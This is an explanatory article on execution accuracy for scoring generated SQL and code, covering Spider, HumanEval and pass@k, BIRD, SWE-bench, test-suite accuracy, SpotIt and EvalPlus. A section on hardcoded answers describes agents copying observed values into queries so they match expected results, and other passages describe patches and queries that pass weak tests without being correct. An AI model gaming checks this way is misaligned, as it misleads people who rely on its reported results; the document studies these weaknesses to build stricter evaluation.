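# Execution accuracy for scoring generated code, and why it fails when results cannot be reproduced

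## How generated code is scored by running it

Execution accuracy measures how often generated code is correct. An evaluator runs each generated program or query, compares its output with an expected output, and reports the share that match. Researchers use it mostly to evaluate language models, and mostly on text-to-SQL and program synthesis. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. Program synthesis is the broader task of writing a program from a description of what it should do. Papers on database queries often abbreviate execution accuracy to EX, while papers on general programming usually report pass@k, a variant that gives a model k attempts at each problem.

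*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a text-to-SQL benchmark of questions about databases, classes the question "How many cars have more than 4 cylinders?" as easy. The benchmark's answer is one line of SQL.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4
```

The reference query, called the "gold" query in many papers, is the one a benchmark treats as correct. To score a model's query, the evaluator runs both queries on the same table of cars and checks whether they return the same count.

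*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the best-known set of problems in program synthesis. One of its Python problems gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do: take a list of integers and return the sum of the odd elements in even positions. Positions count from zero, so [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 5 + 7 = 12. The model writes the body of the function. The evaluator then calls the function on several lists and compares each result with the correct answer. Each of these checks is a unit test.

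The reference result in the first example and the unit tests in the second are both oracles. An oracle is anything used to decide whether an output is right, including a person or another language model. It can err by accepting wrong code (a false accept) or rejecting correct code (a false reject). Evaluators want to know whether code is functionally correct, meaning that it does what the task asked on every valid input. A handful of runs rarely establishes this, so passing the tests is only evidence of functional correctness.

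### Why text similarity lost its place

The older practice was to compare texts. Exact match accepts generated code only if it is identical to the reference. BLEU, a score that came from machine translation, is more lenient and counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. Neither requires anyone to run anything. Both break down because a single task has a great many correct programs. Here are two for the HumanEval problem:

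```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for position, x in enumerate(lst):
        if position % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1:
            total += x
    return total
```

The two functions share little text but return the same number for every list of integers. Inserting one character into the first, to change `lst[::2]` to `lst[1::2]`, makes it read the odd positions, so it returns 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1] instead of 12. With the original first function as the reference, a text score ranks this broken version above the correct loop because its text is almost unchanged.

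Chen and colleagues checked whether this happens with real model output. They computed BLEU scores against the reference solutions for samples from Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public GitHub code, and plotted the scores of passing and failing samples separately for each problem. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and failing programs often had the higher scores. Even if the tests were weak, the failing programs certainly behaved differently from the reference solutions, because each failed a test that the reference passes. A model's BLEU score can therefore improve without the model producing more working code.

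Chen and colleagues also argued for using tests because programmers judge code that way, and some write the tests before the code. They acknowledged that by 2021, researchers working on translating between programming languages and on turning pseudocode into code had already switched to unit tests.

Text-based scores are still used, despite their weaknesses. In *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of language models as judges of software, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which BLEU and its code-specific variant CodeBLEU disagreed with human judgement. They add that such scores can be no better than the reference code they compare against. *CodeForge-MA* (October 2026), a paper on training models to write code in several programming languages, still computed CodeBLEU, but only as a smooth signal of whether training was stable. A pass-or-fail measure is hard to interpret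 early in training, when nearly everything fails. The paper used HumanEval's method for its main result.

### Comparing the results of two queries

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database with the given layout of tables and columns. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, treat equivalence to the reference query as the ideal standard but note that it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine it for every pair of SQL queries. Evaluators therefore use a weaker check, whether the two queries return the same result on one particular database. Equivalent queries always pass this check, but so can queries that would return different results on other data. So if the reference is right and the comparison is fair, execution accuracy on one database can only overstate the share of equivalent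 queries. Exact match can only understate it, because queries with identical text are always equivalent, but equivalent queries can be written differently.

The comparison itself goes as follows.

1. Run the reference query on the benchmark's database and keep the rows. Some benchmarks store the answer instead; XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2024) asks entrants to hand in result tables and not queries.
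2. Run the generated query on the same data, with a time limit. A query that crashes or runs out of time counts as wrong. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, an open-source scoring package from IBM, apply the same rule when the model produces no query at all.
3. Compare the rows as a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but the number of copies does. Every distinct row must occur equally often in both results.
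4. If the question asks for an order, say from oldest to youngest, compare the rows as a list instead. In practice the sign is an `ORDER BY` clause in the reference.
5. Treat the columns by a rule fixed in advance. Column names normally do not count, since a query may label its output freely. Column order counts under a strict rule and not under a looser one.
6. Score 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, then average over all questions.

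In symbols, for N questions with generated queries $\hat{q}_i$, references $q_i$ and databases $D_i$, where $R(q, D)$ is the result of running q on D:

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[R(\hat{q}_i, D_i) \equiv R(q_i, D_i)\right]$$

Most of the difficulty is in defining ≡. Another question in Spider asks how many concerts there are for each stadium. Suppose the reference returns three rows, (Northfield, 2), (Riverside, 1) and (Riverside, 1), where the last two are different stadiums with the same name. Which of four possible outputs count as correct then depends on the comparison rule.

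| Output of the generated query | Multiset of rows, same columns | Set of rows, same columns | Multiset of rows, extra or missing columns allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three rows in another order | accept | accept | accept |
| (Northfield, 2) and a single (Riverside, 1) | reject | accept | reject |
| The three rows with a stadium number added to each | reject | reject | accept |
| The three names without the counts | reject | reject | accept |

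All of these rules are used in practice. BIRD, a large text-to-SQL benchmark, compares results as sets, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues include that rule in their package so that users can reproduce its leaderboard scoring. They also offer a variant that tolerates extra and missing columns, because a request to list customers leaves unclear whether to return names, identification numbers or both. That tolerance is reasonable for the third row of the table, but in the fourth row it accepts an answer that omits what the question asked for. Another variant in the package counts a match only when both results contain rows, because two empty results agree trivially.

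Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, list six relaxations of this kind, among them ignoring row order, duplicate rows, column order and data types. They find that each one produces false accepts when applied and false rejects when omitted, and they attribute this to ambiguity in the questions. "What ages do people have?" could mean a list with one entry per person or a list of distinct ages, and a scorer that discards duplicates accepts both readings for every question in the benchmark. No setting is right for every question, so two execution accuracies are comparable only if the same script produced them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that commonly used scripts differ in how they handle columns, row order and empty results.

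### What Spider measured

The 2018 Spider paper reported a score other than execution accuracy, although the benchmark is often credited with establishing that measure, including by Hassanzadeh and colleagues.

Eleven students wrote its 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct SQL queries over 200 databases, which took about 1,000 hours of work. In the main test the databases are ones that the model did not see in training, so memorised queries are of little use. Yu and colleagues defined three measures: component matching, exact matching and execution accuracy. Their headline figures are for exact matching, now usually called exact set match, which splits both queries into clauses and checks that the clauses contain the same parts in any order. The best model reached 12.4%. (The abstract of *Spider* (2018) in the conference proceedings has 9.7%; the higher figure is from a later revision.)

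The paper defines execution accuracy but reports no results for it, because Yu and colleagues did not ask models to supply the values a query needs to run, such as the number 4 in the query about cars. Models at the time were so bad at choosing the right tables, columns and clauses that the researchers considered this the more pressing problem. They suggested using both measures, because exact matching rejects a correct query with an unfamiliar structure, and execution accuracy accepts a wrong query that happens to return the same result as the reference, such as an empty value.

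*Spider* (2018) changed its official metric in 2020. In January its maintainers explained in the code repository's changelog how a model might obtain the missing values "in order to compute the execution accuracy". The oldest entry in the execution table on Yale's *Spider 1.0* leaderboard dates from May and scored 53.5%. In October Zhong and colleagues still described exact set match as the official metric. On 15 November the maintainers announced in the changelog that the official metric would from then on be test-suite accuracy, which is execution accuracy on several databases chosen to tell a correct query from similar wrong ones. Execution accuracy on a single database was therefore never Spider's only official score, although people tend to quote it.

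The choice of metric can change which system ranks higher. DIN-SQL, which prompts GPT-4, scores 85.3% on Yale's table for execution accuracy and 60% on its table for exact set match. Graphix-3B+PICARD, an earlier system, scores 77.6% and 74.0%, so it is almost 8 points behind on execution accuracy but 14 ahead on exact set match. This is probably partly because Spider's annotators all followed a protocol and chose the same pattern when several equivalent queries were possible. A model trained on Spider's queries can learn those patterns, while a general model with a few examples in its prompt writes SQL in its own way and loses marks on exact set match. Some of DIN-SQL's lead in execution accuracy could also come from false accepts, and the two tables alone are not enough to rule this out.

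### HumanEval and pass@k

HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a function signature, a description, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already holds solutions to most published exercises. A sample counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. Chen and colleagues chose not to give partial credit, unlike APPS, an earlier benchmark that also reported the share of individual tests passed.

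Language models produce different code each time they answer, so a single attempt per problem is a noisy measurement. It also says little about a user who can ask again. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success, but that yields one yes or no per problem and varies a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of samples (they used 200), count the c that pass, and calculate what would happen on average if someone drew k of the n at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to draw k samples and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways to draw only failures. The chance of at least one success is therefore

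$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average of this quantity over the problems. If fewer than k samples failed, every draw must include a success and the value is 1.

Suppose c = 3 of n = 20 samples pass. There are 15,504 ways to draw five samples from the twenty, and 6,188 ways to draw five from the seventeen failures. The probability that all five fail is therefore 6,188/15,504, or 0.399, so pass@5 is about 0.60. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n = 0.15, which is ordinary execution accuracy with tests as the oracle.

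The formula with binomial coefficients gives an unbiased estimate. Using that 0.15 to compute the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds gives 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 0.56, but this method gives results that are too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so chance errors in the estimate of p lower the result more than they raise it. The binomial formula can involve very large numbers. With 200 samples and k = 100, its denominator has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues avoid such numbers by multiplying small fractions one at a time. In the example, the product is 13/18 × 14/19 × 15/20, again 0.399.

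With one sample per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, GPT-J (an open model of the time) solved 11.4%, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 samples Codex solved 70.2%, but that figure depends on using the tests to choose among the samples. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. They measured the difference on Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions. At least one of its 100 samples passed for 77.5% of the problems, but the figure fell to 44.5% when they chose one sample without the tests, taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

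The score also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's samples are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one sample has to succeed. So comparing two models at a fixed temperature can favour one of them for reasons unrelated to coding ability.

Scoring code this way means running programs that nobody has read, so it requires safeguards. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted programs cannot alter the host machine or persist on it, with firewall rules that block network traffic the experiment doesn't need.

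### BIRD, Spider 2.0 and SWE-bench

Newer benchmarks apply the same principle to larger tasks. BIRD, described in *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* (2023), has 12,751 pairs of questions and SQL queries over 95 databases. The databases total 33.4 gigabytes, and their values are often as untidy as in the real sources they came from. Google's Gemini-SQL2 had the highest execution accuracy by mid-2026, 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

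Spider 2.0 has 632 problems from company data systems. The databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and the solutions often exceed 100 lines of SQL. Spider 2.0-Snow is a set of 547 questions on the Snowflake cloud platform. At the end of May 2026, a system called Native mini led XLANG Lab's leaderboard for this set with a score of 90.31%.

In SWE-bench, a model writes a patch for a real issue from a software project on GitHub, and the evaluator checks the patch with unit tests. The Verified subset contains 500 tasks that human experts reviewed. Claude Opus 5 led on this subset with 97.0% on 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI no longer runs new models on it because scores have saturated.

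These scores measure whole systems, not just models. On Spider 2.0-Snow, Claude 4 Sonnet scores 25.78% inside the benchmark's own Spider-Agent and 61.43% inside another team's agent. The effect is smaller on SWE-bench Verified. GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% there with the plain harness that Vals AI uses as its standard and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. BIRD has a separate track that restricts retrieval, elaborate preprocessing and agents, on which Google Cloud reported 76.13% in November 2025. Execution accuracy measures only whether the submitted code gave the expected output, not how many drafts came before it.

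### Four assumptions behind the score

"Execution accuracy" can also mean the share of queries that run without an error, which is a much weaker property. In *GROUND*, a study of language models that answer questions about company data, Pillai (2026) gives examples of queries that run but return wrong answers. For instance, a query that counts the lines on repair orders when the question was about repair orders will return a number that is too high, with no error. Pillai considers this worse than a crash, because after a crash the user at least knows that something went wrong. When a paper reports execution accuracy, the first thing to check is whether anyone compared the output with an expected result.

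Even in the proper sense, the score is only as good as four assumptions.

Running code exposes an error only if the data or tests make the wrong code produce a different result from the right code. If every car in a table has six cylinders, counting the cars with more than 4 cylinders gives the same answer as counting those with more than 5. Unit tests may also miss edge cases, as He and colleagues point out, and a set of seven or eight tests per function can easily do so.

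The reference must be correct. Zhong and colleagues found a reference query in Spider that selects cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000, in that order. No city can match, so a model that writes the range in the correct order is marked wrong whenever the data contain a city of that size. Audits of BIRD and SWE-bench Pro have checked for such errors on a large scale.

The result must be repeatable. A stored answer to "how many orders came in this week?" is out of date by the following week. If two people tie for oldest, a query for the single oldest person may return either one when it doesn't specify how to break the tie.

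Execution accuracy can be measured only if someone can run the code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) names this limit alongside the dependence on good tests. Running code requires a working environment with the right software, data and permissions, and setting one up takes work even for ordinary programs. For code that trains an AI model or collects data from live websites, even constructing a test can be hard, according to He and colleagues.

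## Wrong code that produces the right output

Whether execution accuracy catches a wrong query depends on the data. Take this table of employees.

| name | department | salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Engineering | 72,000 |
| Ben | Engineering | 58,000 |
| Chloe | Engineering | 64,000 |
| Dev | Sales | 41,000 |
| Elena | Sales | 55,000 |

A user asks which engineers earn more than $50,000. The reference filters on department and salary, but the generated query leaves out the salary.

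```sql
-- reference
SELECT name FROM employees
WHERE department = 'Engineering' AND salary > 50000

-- generated
SELECT name FROM employees
WHERE department = 'Engineering'
```

Both queries return Ada, Ben and Chloe because every engineer in the table earns more than $50,000, so execution accuracy counts the generated query as correct. Adding a sixth row, (Farid, Engineering, 47,000), exposes the error, since the generated query now returns Farid and the reference query does not. Dev also earns less than $50,000, but Dev's row doesn't expose the error because the department filter removes it from both results. To expose a missing condition, a row has to fail that condition and satisfy all the others. The more conditions a query has, the less likely a given database is to contain such a row for each of them.

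In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) illustrate a false accept with a query that is missing a salary filter. They also warn that when test data is sparse, two queries more often match because both return empty results.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found 688 pairs of different questions in Spider's development set whose reference queries return identical results on the benchmark's own databases. A model could answer either question with the query for the other and still be marked correct. When they ran the same queries on several databases instead of one, only three pairs (0.44%) still matched.

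### Why every check is partial

The undecidability of SQL query equivalence follows from a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot. He proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether some finite structure satisfies it. A database is a finite structure, and SQL can express any such formula as a query that returns rows only when the formula holds. A program that decided equivalence could compare that query with one that never returns rows, and so decide whether any finite structure satisfies the formula, which Trakhtenbrot proved impossible in general.

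A program can look for a difference between two queries by running both on larger and larger databases. If the queries differ, it will eventually reach a database that shows the difference. If they are equivalent, the search never ends, because the program can never rule out a difference on some larger database.

Practical tools can therefore check equivalence only within limits. *SeQLean* (2026) contrasts two of them. VeriEQL can handle any query that it can translate into logic, but only for databases up to a fixed size. QED proves equivalence for databases of every size, but only for a restricted part of SQL. Running both queries on test data works for any executable query, but gives the weakest evidence that they are equivalent.

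### Test-suite accuracy

Zhong and colleagues still scored queries by running them, but they chose the databases more carefully. They built a test suite of databases for each reference query in three steps.

1. Make neighbours of the reference by changing one thing at a time: a number, a string, a comparison operator or a column name, or by dropping part of the query. Neighbours of the salary query include versions with `salary >= 50000`, with `salary > 50001` and with no salary filter. Zhong and colleagues avoid making two changes at once because they can cancel out. For whole numbers, `> 50000` and `>= 50001` mean the same thing.
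2. Generate random databases with the right tables, column types and links between tables. If one table refers to another, the generator fills the second one first and draws the referring values from it. Numbers come from the whole 64-bit range, so a salary of exactly 50,000 would almost never occur by chance. The generator therefore also inserts the constants in the reference and values close to them.
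3. Go through the random databases one by one and keep a database only if it separates the reference from a neighbour that none of the databases kept so far can separate.

In the notation used for execution accuracy, with q as the reference and N(q) as its neighbours, the aim is the smallest set of databases S that separates them all:

$$\min |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall q' \in N(q),\ \exists D \in S:\ R(q', D) \not\equiv R(q, D)$$

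The one-by-one procedure may not find the smallest set, but the set it finds is small enough to use. A generated query counts as correct only if its result matches the reference's on every database in the suite.

Spider's development set has 1,034 questions, and each reference query had 94 neighbours on average. On the original databases, 5% of the neighbours gave the same output as their references. With a thousand random databases per schema, less than 1% still did, and most of those turned out to be equivalent to the reference. Building the suites took about a week on 16 processors, and an average of 42 databases remained for each question. Running all the reference queries on them takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with just over a minute on the original data.

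Zhong and colleagues then rescored 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard. Execution accuracy on the original databases was 6.5 points higher than test-suite accuracy on average, and 9 points higher in the worst case. The gap grew with difficulty, from 3.6 points on easy questions to 11.0 on the hardest. The two metrics ranked the systems almost identically overall (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order), but the correlation was only 0.82 on the hardest questions. So testing on a single database was enough to rank systems roughly in 2020, but it overstated their accuracy, especially on complex queries.

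A suite can still miss errors. One Spider query counts dogs younger than the average age. Changing `<` to `<=` affects the result only if a dog is exactly the average age, which rarely happens in random data. More generally, the suite is built from the reference alone. If a model adds a pointless condition such as `AND name <> 'Quentin'`, its query will pass unless one of the databases has a well-paid engineer called Quentin. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that someone could construct queries to fool the metric, and recommended checking it again later because researchers would start to optimise for it. They examined 100 model queries that the suites accepted and exact set match rejected, and found that all were equivalent to their references. However, SQL experts in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* later found errors in both directions.

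### SpotIt: searching for a database that separates two queries

The tool in *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes both queries and searches for a database on which their results differ. It uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist.

The salary example shows how this works. Start with a table of one row, and leave its department d and its salary s unknown. Both queries return the name in that row if they keep it, so their results differ exactly when one keeps the row and the other doesn't:

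$$(d = \text{Engineering} \wedge s > 50000) \neq (d = \text{Engineering})$$

This holds when d is Engineering and s is at most 50,000. The solver will return such a row, for example Farid's, so nobody has to guess which row is missing from the test data.

SpotIt first searches for a database with at most one row per table on which the two queries return different results. If the solver proves that none exists, SpotIt allows two rows, and continues up to five. When the solver finds a database, SpotIt runs both queries on it in a real database engine to confirm the difference, because the translation of SQL into logic is not fully exact. Between 93% and 96% of the databases found passed this check, and SpotIt discards the rest. It also leaves a query marked correct if the search runs out of time or the SQL is unsupported, so its errors in all these cases favour the model.

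Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt on VeriEQL, which could translate only 84% to 87% of the relevant query pairs from BIRD, and added operations on strings and dates. VeriEQL stored a date as a single integer, which is enough to compare two dates but not to extract the year from one. SpotIt uses separate integers for year, month and day, with conditions for the length of each month and for leap years. With these additions, it could translate 94% to 97% of the pairs. When SpotIt found a database on which the two queries returned different results, it took less than four seconds on average.

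They applied it to ten systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD's development set, checking only the queries that had passed the ordinary test. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points, or by 10.2 to 14.3 points when they also tested each system's queries on the databases found for the other systems. Under this stricter version, CSC-SQL with a 32-billion-parameter model dropped from first to fourth in the ranking, and Alpha-SQL dropped from third to sixth. These figures measure disagreement with the reference query, and in a hand-checked sample the reference was often the one at fault.

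SpotIt is less useful on harder SQL. On the 135 Spider 2.0 questions that run in SQLite, a small database engine, it could translate only 51% of the relevant pairs for GPT-5 and 61% for OmniSQL. Half of the unsupported queries used window functions, which compute a value for each row from a group of related rows. Even with this limited coverage, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 36.3%.

The five-row limit also matters. For the CSC-SQL system, the search found many more differences with two rows than with one, but few more beyond three. Typical errors therefore seem to show up within a few rows, but some differences need far more data. A query for customers with more than 1,000 orders and one for customers with more than 1,001 return the same result on every database with at most 1,000 orders. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) criticises SpotIt for reporting the share of queries that pass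 the five-row search as accuracy. It points out that in one set of VeriEQL results, a fifth of the pairs that had passed a bounded search were inequivalent.

The same paper shows that a bounded search can decide whether two conjunctive queries, which join tables and filter on equality, are equivalent. If two such queries differ, they differ on some database with at most $2^w|Q|$ rows, where |Q| is the number of table references in the query and w is the number of columns it reads whose values can add duplicate rows to the result. For example, one query lists the distinct names of VIP customers, and another lists a name once for each VIP customer who has it. Their results differ only when two VIP customers share a name, which requires two rows. This matches the bound, since w and |Q| are both 1. If a search of all databases up to the bound finds no difference, the queries are equivalent. Many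 benchmark queries fall outside this class, though, because they sort rows or compute averages.

Bounded search is also useful in training. Rewarding a model for matching results also rewards queries that match by coincidence, and the model can learn from those. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) therefore runs VeriEQL on queries whose results already match, with at most two rows per table and a 30-second limit.

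### Databases that no real system would contain

Stricter tests can wrongly reject correct code, because random or solver-made data may break rules that real data always follow. Zhong and colleagues raised this problem with their own method. Suppose a database of basketball games has two score columns and a column recording whether team A won. On real data, filtering on `A_wins` and filtering on `scoreA > scoreB` give the same games. A random generator doesn't enforce this relationship, so it can produce a game that team A lost despite having the higher score. The two filters then give different results, and the test suite rejects a query that would be right for every real game.

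One remedy is to learn the rules from the benchmark's own data. Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, extract five kinds of constraint and add them to the solver's conditions:

- the range of a numeric column;
- the permitted values of a column with at most 30 distinct ones;
- columns that are never empty;
- columns that determine another column, as a country code determines a country name;
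- pairs of numeric columns in which one value is never larger than the other.

Some patterns in a test database are accidental, however, and treating them as rules would again hide differences between queries. One question in BIRD asks about districts where average income is above $8,000 but no more than $9,000. The generated query uses `> 8000`, while the reference uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which includes 8,000. Incomes in BIRD's data start at 8,110, so both queries return the same result. If the solver takes 8,110 as the lowest possible income, it cannot try 8,000, the only value that separates the queries. Tremante and colleagues therefore ask a language model whether each constraint would hold outside the test data, and let it widen ranges that are too narrow. Of 6,264 extracted constraints, 1,916 remained. In this example, the solver then found a separating database with an income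 of 8,000. The constraints also made some of the database's other values more realistic. For example, one account type was a value that occurs in BIRD's data instead of a string of digits.

They scored the same ten systems with and without the validated constraints. Four of the systems show the pattern.

| System | Ordinary execution accuracy | SpotIt | SpotIt with validated constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
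| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.32% | 60.10% | 63.43% |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 60.89% | 63.56% |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 56.91% | 60.56% |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 60.50% | 63.17% |

Across all ten systems, the constraints removed between a quarter and a third of the drop in accuracy, so the objection is partly right. But accuracy was still 6 to 9 points below the ordinary score, so unrealistic data explain only a minority of the differences that SpotIt found. The extraction also cannot recover every rule. The basketball query would still fail because none of the five kinds of constraint can express that `A_wins` depends on a comparison of two other columns.

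What counts as realistic depends on the application, and Tremante and colleagues leave the final choice of constraints to the user. *ParSEval*, a tool by Chen, Miao and colleagues that generates test databases for customised benchmarks, also lets users choose which integrity rules the data must obey.

### Queries that hardcode the answer

A query can match the expected result without computing anything. If the correct answer is 42, `SELECT 42` returns it. An agent that has already queried the database can copy the values it saw into its final query. The result is correct at the time, but the query will still return 42 after the data change.

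Running queries like this on a second database with different contents would expose most of them. But the evaluator then needs a reference query to compute the right answer on the new data, because a stored result applies only to the original data. Spider 2.0-Snow is scored against stored results, and its public files contain reference queries for only 120 of its 547 questions.

EmergenceAI's *Spider2-E*, a corrected version of Spider 2.0-Snow, checks the text of each query for hardcoded answers. Without running the query, the scoring script gives zero to a `SELECT` with no `FROM` clause, which reads no table, and to a query with a `CASE` expression that maps at least two fixed values to fixed strings of 20 characters or more. Such an expression is a lookup table of answers, for instance one that turns five blockchain identifiers into the five wallet addresses that the question asks for.

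The script warns about but does not reject lists of constants in a `VALUES` clause and constant rows joined with `UNION ALL`, because legitimate queries often use them for small reference tables. EmergenceAI also tried comparing the constants in a query with the values in the expected result, but dropped the idea because a correct query may have to name an industry code or a medical concept that also appears in the answer. The `CASE` rule has no known false rejections on the original 547 questions, and users can switch off the rejections.

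Rules this narrow are easy to get around. `SELECT 42 FROM cars_data LIMIT 1` has a `FROM` clause and no `CASE` expression, so neither rule rejects it. The rules catch cruder hardcoding, but a low number of rejections doesn't show that the remaining queries compute their answers.

### EvalPlus and the tests in HumanEval

Unit tests can miss errors, just as a small database can. Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). They used it to measure how many errors HumanEval's tests had missed.

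One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns the distinct elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly, but its last line converted the sorted list to a set, and Python sets have no guaranteed order. The elements happened to come out sorted for HumanEval's test inputs, but when both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

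To find inputs like this, EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests, and asks for difficult inputs. This gives about 30 inputs per problem. A program then makes many more through small changes that depend on the data type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1 from it, repeats or removes part of a string, or inserts, replaces or removes items in a list. Some of the new inputs make no sense for the problem, such as a negative length, so Liu and colleagues wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 problems and discarded inputs that broke them. They ran the reference solution to get the right output for each remaining input, so they first had to check and rewrite the references.

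The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6, by their count, to 764. They tested 26 models, and almost every score fell. GPT-4 went from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. The largest relative drop was 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored below ChatGPT on the original tests, at 71.3%, but above it on the new ones, at 67.1%. These models are now old, but the results showed that weak tests could change the order of models as well as inflate their scores.

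Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of tests that would be almost as strict as the full set. They first made small changes to the reference solutions, much as Zhong and colleagues did with SQL queries, and selected tests that caught the changed versions. GPT-4 scored 82.9% on these tests, well above its 76.2% on the full set. When they instead selected tests that had caught wrong programs written by other models, GPT-4 scored 78.7%, with only about 14 tests per problem. Models evidently make mistakes that small changes to a correct program don't reproduce. The same may be true of SQL, in which case a test suite that distinguishes a reference query from slightly changed versions could still miss wrong queries written by models.

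### Patches that pass SWE-bench but behave wrongly

The tests in SWE-bench Verified also miss errors, even though experts reviewed its tasks. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the passing patches of three coding agents that had solved 53% to 62% of the Verified tasks.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something elsewhere in the project. Wang and colleagues first ran all the developers' tests on the passing patches, and 7.8% failed. This lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average. Failures over coding conventions, such as trailing spaces, were not counted.

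PatchDiff uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It compares each agent's patch with the developers' fix, concentrating on functions that contain or call the changed code. It runs each test 20 times with both patches to exclude tests that fail at random. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

One SWE-bench task was to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy doesn't allow points with imaginary coordinates, but when automatic evaluation was off, it also rejected points with real coordinates. The developers corrected the check. An agent's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted real coordinates but also imaginary ones. The patch passed because SWE-bench's tests didn't include imaginary coordinates with evaluation off.

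A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The uncertain ones were mostly cases where the issue did not specify the behaviour. In one, the issue required only that a figure could be saved without an error. The agent's patch made the figure's drawing surface unavailable after reloading, while the developers' fix kept it available, and nothing in the issue indicated which was right. Extrapolating from the 22 wrong patches, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that the agents' scores were about 6.4 points too high. This estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong, so the true figure could be higher.

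In a later study, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing ones did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the 30 best agents, more than the earlier study found. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. Neither study covers newer systems such as Claude Opus 5, so the share of wrong patches among current results may differ.

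The figure of almost 20% probably includes some correct patches. The new tests rely on the developers' fix, and some required details that only that fix happened to have. The SWE-ABS team found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before the main evaluation, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), but some seem to have remained. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) classed 55 of 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework, as wrong, mostly because they failed the SWE-ABS tests. For 32 of the 55, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checks.

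## Correct code rejected because of a faulty reference or test

Execution accuracy is fair to a correct query only if the reference is right and no other answer would be.

*Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, gives an example of a wrong reference in Spider 2.0-Snow. The question asks for a daily weather summary within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but this function takes the longitude first on Snowflake, so the reference looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine. A query with the coordinates in the right order is marked wrong.

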